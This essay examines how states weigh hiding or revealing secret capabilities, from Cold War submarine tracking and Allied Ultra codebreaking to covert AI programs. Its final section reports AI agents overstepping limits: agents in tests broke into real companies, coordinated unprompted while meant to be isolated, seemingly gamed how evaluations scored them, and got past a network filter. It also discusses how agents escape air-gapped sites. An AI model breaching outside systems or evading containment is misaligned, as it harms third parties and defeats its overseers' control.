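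Their main test case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which Long described in *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet war plans that it could not easily get elsewhere, and the Navy thought the Soviets could fix this vulnerability fairly easily. The Navy kept the capability secret until John Walker, one of its communications specialists, sold it to Moscow. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home to protect them.

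By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to track Soviet submarines. It also believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter ones, so admirals spoke much more openly about this tracking, including to Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The case fits the theory, but it concerns one country and one technology. The contrast between the two periods may also be less sharp than it looks. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect American attacks on Soviet missile submarines. But saying that you would hunt submarines reveals less than showing how well you can find them. Holmes also suggests that the Soviets had always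 preferred to keep their submarines near home and did so once their missiles could fly far enough, so Walker's spying may not explain the whole change.

Two smaller cases also fit the same pattern. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it relied on, and the U.S. government never mentioned it. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic to show that the Soviet government was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were slow to make changes.

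The theory gives states less reason to reveal a capability in a crisis. A rival that backed down over a disputed island, for example, might repair its weaknesses and return two years later. In a major war, Green and Long expect states simply to use the capabilities they have.

#### How AI changes the choice

A general AI model can find many software flaws, so losing one matters less. One of Mahnken's criteria for revealing a capability is how quickly the state could take the next step. A state whose model found new flaws every week could show a rival one of them and keep the rest. But the rival might then search the same software with its own models and repair many of the other flaws before the state could use them.

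Submarines take much longer to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders started in 2020 and plan to finish in 2031. A state that could find such submarines might therefore reveal that it can without soon losing the ability. However, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a rival could respond sooner with decoys and jamming. Threats to a country's nuclear forces are also the most likely to provoke a desperate attack.

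A state can sometimes avoid the dilemma by showing what a system does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false details of the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The deception may have helped, or stealth may just have been hard to counter. Part of this account comes from someone who helped run the deception and had some reason to think well of it.

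AI is unusually well suited to demonstrating a capability while revealing little about how it was built. A state could invite a rival to choose an unsolved mathematical problem, then send back a proof the next day. The proof would reveal a good deal about the model's capability, nothing about its weights, and perhaps very little about its training. But the rival would learn that such a model was possible, which could be enough for it to start a larger program. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate a related danger, that technology will spread once a state has revealed it.

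### How the Allies hid their codebreaking

The best evidence that a state can use a secret capability for years without exposing it is Allied codebreaking in the Second World War. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read messages that the German armed forces had encrypted on Enigma machines. The Allies used the name Ultra for the intelligence they got from these and other broken ciphers. They used it against submarines and supply ships and to prepare the Normandy landings. The British public learned about Ultra only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, an officer who had supervised its distribution, published a book about it.

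Ultra was an obvious thing to hide by Green and Long's criteria, because it was irreplaceable and Germany could have countered it by changing its cipher machines. After the submarine fleet adopted a new four-rotor Enigma in February 1942, the codebreakers could not read its Atlantic messages for ten months.

The Allies protected Ultra by giving the enemy another explanation for each success. Before attacking supply ships bound for North Africa, they sent an aircraft or submarine to be seen near the ships. They also sent two or three search missions elsewhere, so that their own crews wouldn't wonder why the first plane always found the ships. The Axis forces concluded that the Allies had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when the Allies had only 25.

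Once, five ships left Naples at a critical moment, and the Allies had no time to send a search plane before attacking. They sank all five, then radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples. The Germans reportedly decrypted the message and believed it.

German confidence in Enigma greatly helped the Allies hide that they had broken it. Admiral Karl Dönitz became suspicious after three of his submarines met at a tiny Caribbean island and a British destroyer promptly appeared. He ordered a review, which concluded that Enigma was not to blame.

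#### What the cover stories cost

In the Atlantic, the Allies often knew where a German submarine was but did not attack until they had arranged a cover story, such as a search plane that appeared to find it by chance. Some submarines presumably escaped in the meantime. The decoy searches also took aircraft away from other work.

Keeping Ultra secret from people on the Allied side caused other losses. Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers, received some information from Ultra without learning its source. He dismissed orders to bomb German oil plants as a distraction, not knowing that the people behind the orders could read German reports of the damage. Green and Long describe a similar problem in modern American war games, where players hear that secret weapons, which one organizer called "magic pixie dust," exist but not what they do.

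Before the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, Ultra warned of a large raid but did not identify the city. When Winston Churchill turned back to London that day, he expected the bombs to fall there. The most famous story of harm accepted to protect Ultra, Winterbotham's claim that Churchill knew in advance about the raid on Coventry and did nothing, is therefore a myth.

Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought Ultra had shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two, according to the British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work*. He called it a "war-shortener" rather than a war winner. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, and Hinsley may have been biased because he had worked at Bletchley Park. Still, even half a year would have been a very large benefit from a capability that the Allies deliberately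 underused.

John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, leaked the Ultra secret by telling Moscow that Britain had broken Enigma. The leak did little harm to the war effort because the Soviet Union was fighting on Britain's side, but secrets leaked from an AI program might reach an enemy.

#### Cover stories for an AI system

A state would have better cover today in one respect. If a rival discovered that someone had stolen its documents, the thief could have been a team of skilled people or a criminal using a commercial model. As public models improve, a secret system can do more without looking extraordinary.

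The rival would also be harder to fool than Dönitz. German officers thought breaking Enigma on that scale was close to impossible, while every major government now expects its rivals to use AI. Several unlikely successes in a row would probably make the rival suspect a secret system fairly early, even if it couldn't tell how good the system was.

### Which uses show the least

| Use | What a rival might notice at the time | What might give it away later |
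|---|---|---|
| AI and weapons research | Only the data center and its power use | Weapons tests, new equipment or economic gains |
| Planning and analysis at home | Very little | Decisions that seem too well informed |
| Cyber espionage | Intrusions, if its defenders find them | Signs that the state has read its documents |
| Influence campaigns | The messages themselves | Similarities among thousands of accounts |
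| Cyber sabotage | The damage | An investigation of the damage |

#### Research

Internal research is the use least likely to reveal the system, because the system never has to access a foreign computer or persuade a foreign citizen. It can propose an experiment, run it on the state's own chips and pass the result to the next copy of itself. GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for 27 years partly because it never used it.

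Automated research is the easiest use to hide, but it needs the most chips, which makes the program the hardest to hide while the state is building it. A small cyber program is easier to build in secret but harder to use without revealing it.

The system's results eventually have to leave the laboratory. A missile has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and foreign radars and satellites watch for launches. Holmes notes that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to perform badly if its users never practice under realistic conditions.

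Leaders may also refuse to trust a system that nobody has tested in the real world. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked on the same podcast as Winter-Levy whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If a system had an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would locate all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). One missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

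Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation: destroy all its weapons first, disable the networks that control them, or build much better missile defenses. A state could research all three in secret. But destroying all the weapons would require tracking submarines with many sensors at sea, and missile defenses need interceptors that others can see. An attack on the control networks would be much easier to hide, although testing it on the real networks would risk discovery.

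Economic gains would probably attract less attention than weapons. If secret research added half a percentage point to the growth of a $20 trillion economy, the gain would be $100 billion in the first year. Economists could easily attribute that to commercial AI or to errors in the statistics. A cheap new battery or a cure for a common disease would be harder to explain, and the state might have to make up a story about who discovered it.

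#### Planning and analysis

A system that reads intercepts or plans negotiations can also stay on a closed network, though every official who uses it could reveal it. Otherwise, rivals see only the decisions. They may put one shrewd offer down to good judgment, but if a diplomat seems to know their limit every time, they would probably begin to suspect a spy or a powerful AI system. To avoid this, the state might have to ignore some of the system's best advice, as the Allies left some Ultra intelligence unused to protect its source.

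#### Cyber operations and influence campaigns

Stealing documents is much harder to detect than destroying equipment, but the risk of discovery grows with each intrusion. If each intrusion had a 3% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance of at least one discovery in 50 intrusions would be 78%. Discovery would give the victim a sample of the system's work and a reason to repair the flaw that was exploited, though it wouldn't prove that an AI system was responsible.

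A state attacked with a decisive AI system might keep the attack secret. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* discusses Austin Carson's finding that even enemies such as the United States and Soviet Union have sometimes helped hide each other's covert interventions, to avoid pressure to escalate. Carson studied military interventions, so his finding may not apply to AI systems. If it does, rival governments could know about a system without the public finding out.

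An influence campaign is harder to hide, because its messages have to reach the public. Researchers can collect them and look for accounts that behave alike. But they would struggle to tell whether a decisive system or an ordinary one wrote the messages, since commercial models write fluently in most major languages. When a Chinese-linked operation used Claude, Anthropic could see its requests. A state could avoid exposing its requests to an AI company by running the campaign on a secret model.

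### When the system gives itself away

Even if a state decided never to use its system outside the laboratory, an accident could reveal it. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, reached external computers several times while companies were testing or training them.

In the largest known case, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over three days beginning on July 11. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI worked out only four days later, on July 20, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

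METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on a real company, though no one had told them to. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

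Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April. In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

A secret program would be in a much worse position than either company after such an accident. OpenAI could publish a report and help the victim, but a covert program would have to stay silent while the victim and its investigators studied the evidence. They would probably ask the leading AI companies first. If the companies could show that their agents weren't involved, the investigators would suspect states with enough chips to run hundreds of capable agents.

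OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to itself, so the incidents don't show that outsiders would have identified the culprit. Some of Anthropic's breaches also stayed out of the news for about three months. A secret program might stay secret after one small accident, but if it ran for four years with controls no better than the companies', it would probably have more than one.

#### What an isolated network would change

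The surest protection is to keep the program's computers physically disconnected from the internet. A software filter is less safe because it can contain a mistake that an agent finds. The program would need separate machines for everything its staff did online.

Staff would still have to bring in data and software and take out results, usually on disks. Malicious code reached Iran's disconnected computers at Natanz on removable drives, and an agent's code could leave a closed site in the same way. The state could reduce the risk by letting out only short printed answers, but that would make the system much less useful for writing software.

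Research would suffer least from isolation. The program could store a large copy of the public internet inside the site, and AI agents could practice on copies of foreign software. Cyber operations would be harder because their targets are outside the site. People could carry out the system's plans by hand, but they would work far more slowly than it would and might lose much of the advantage that made it decisive.
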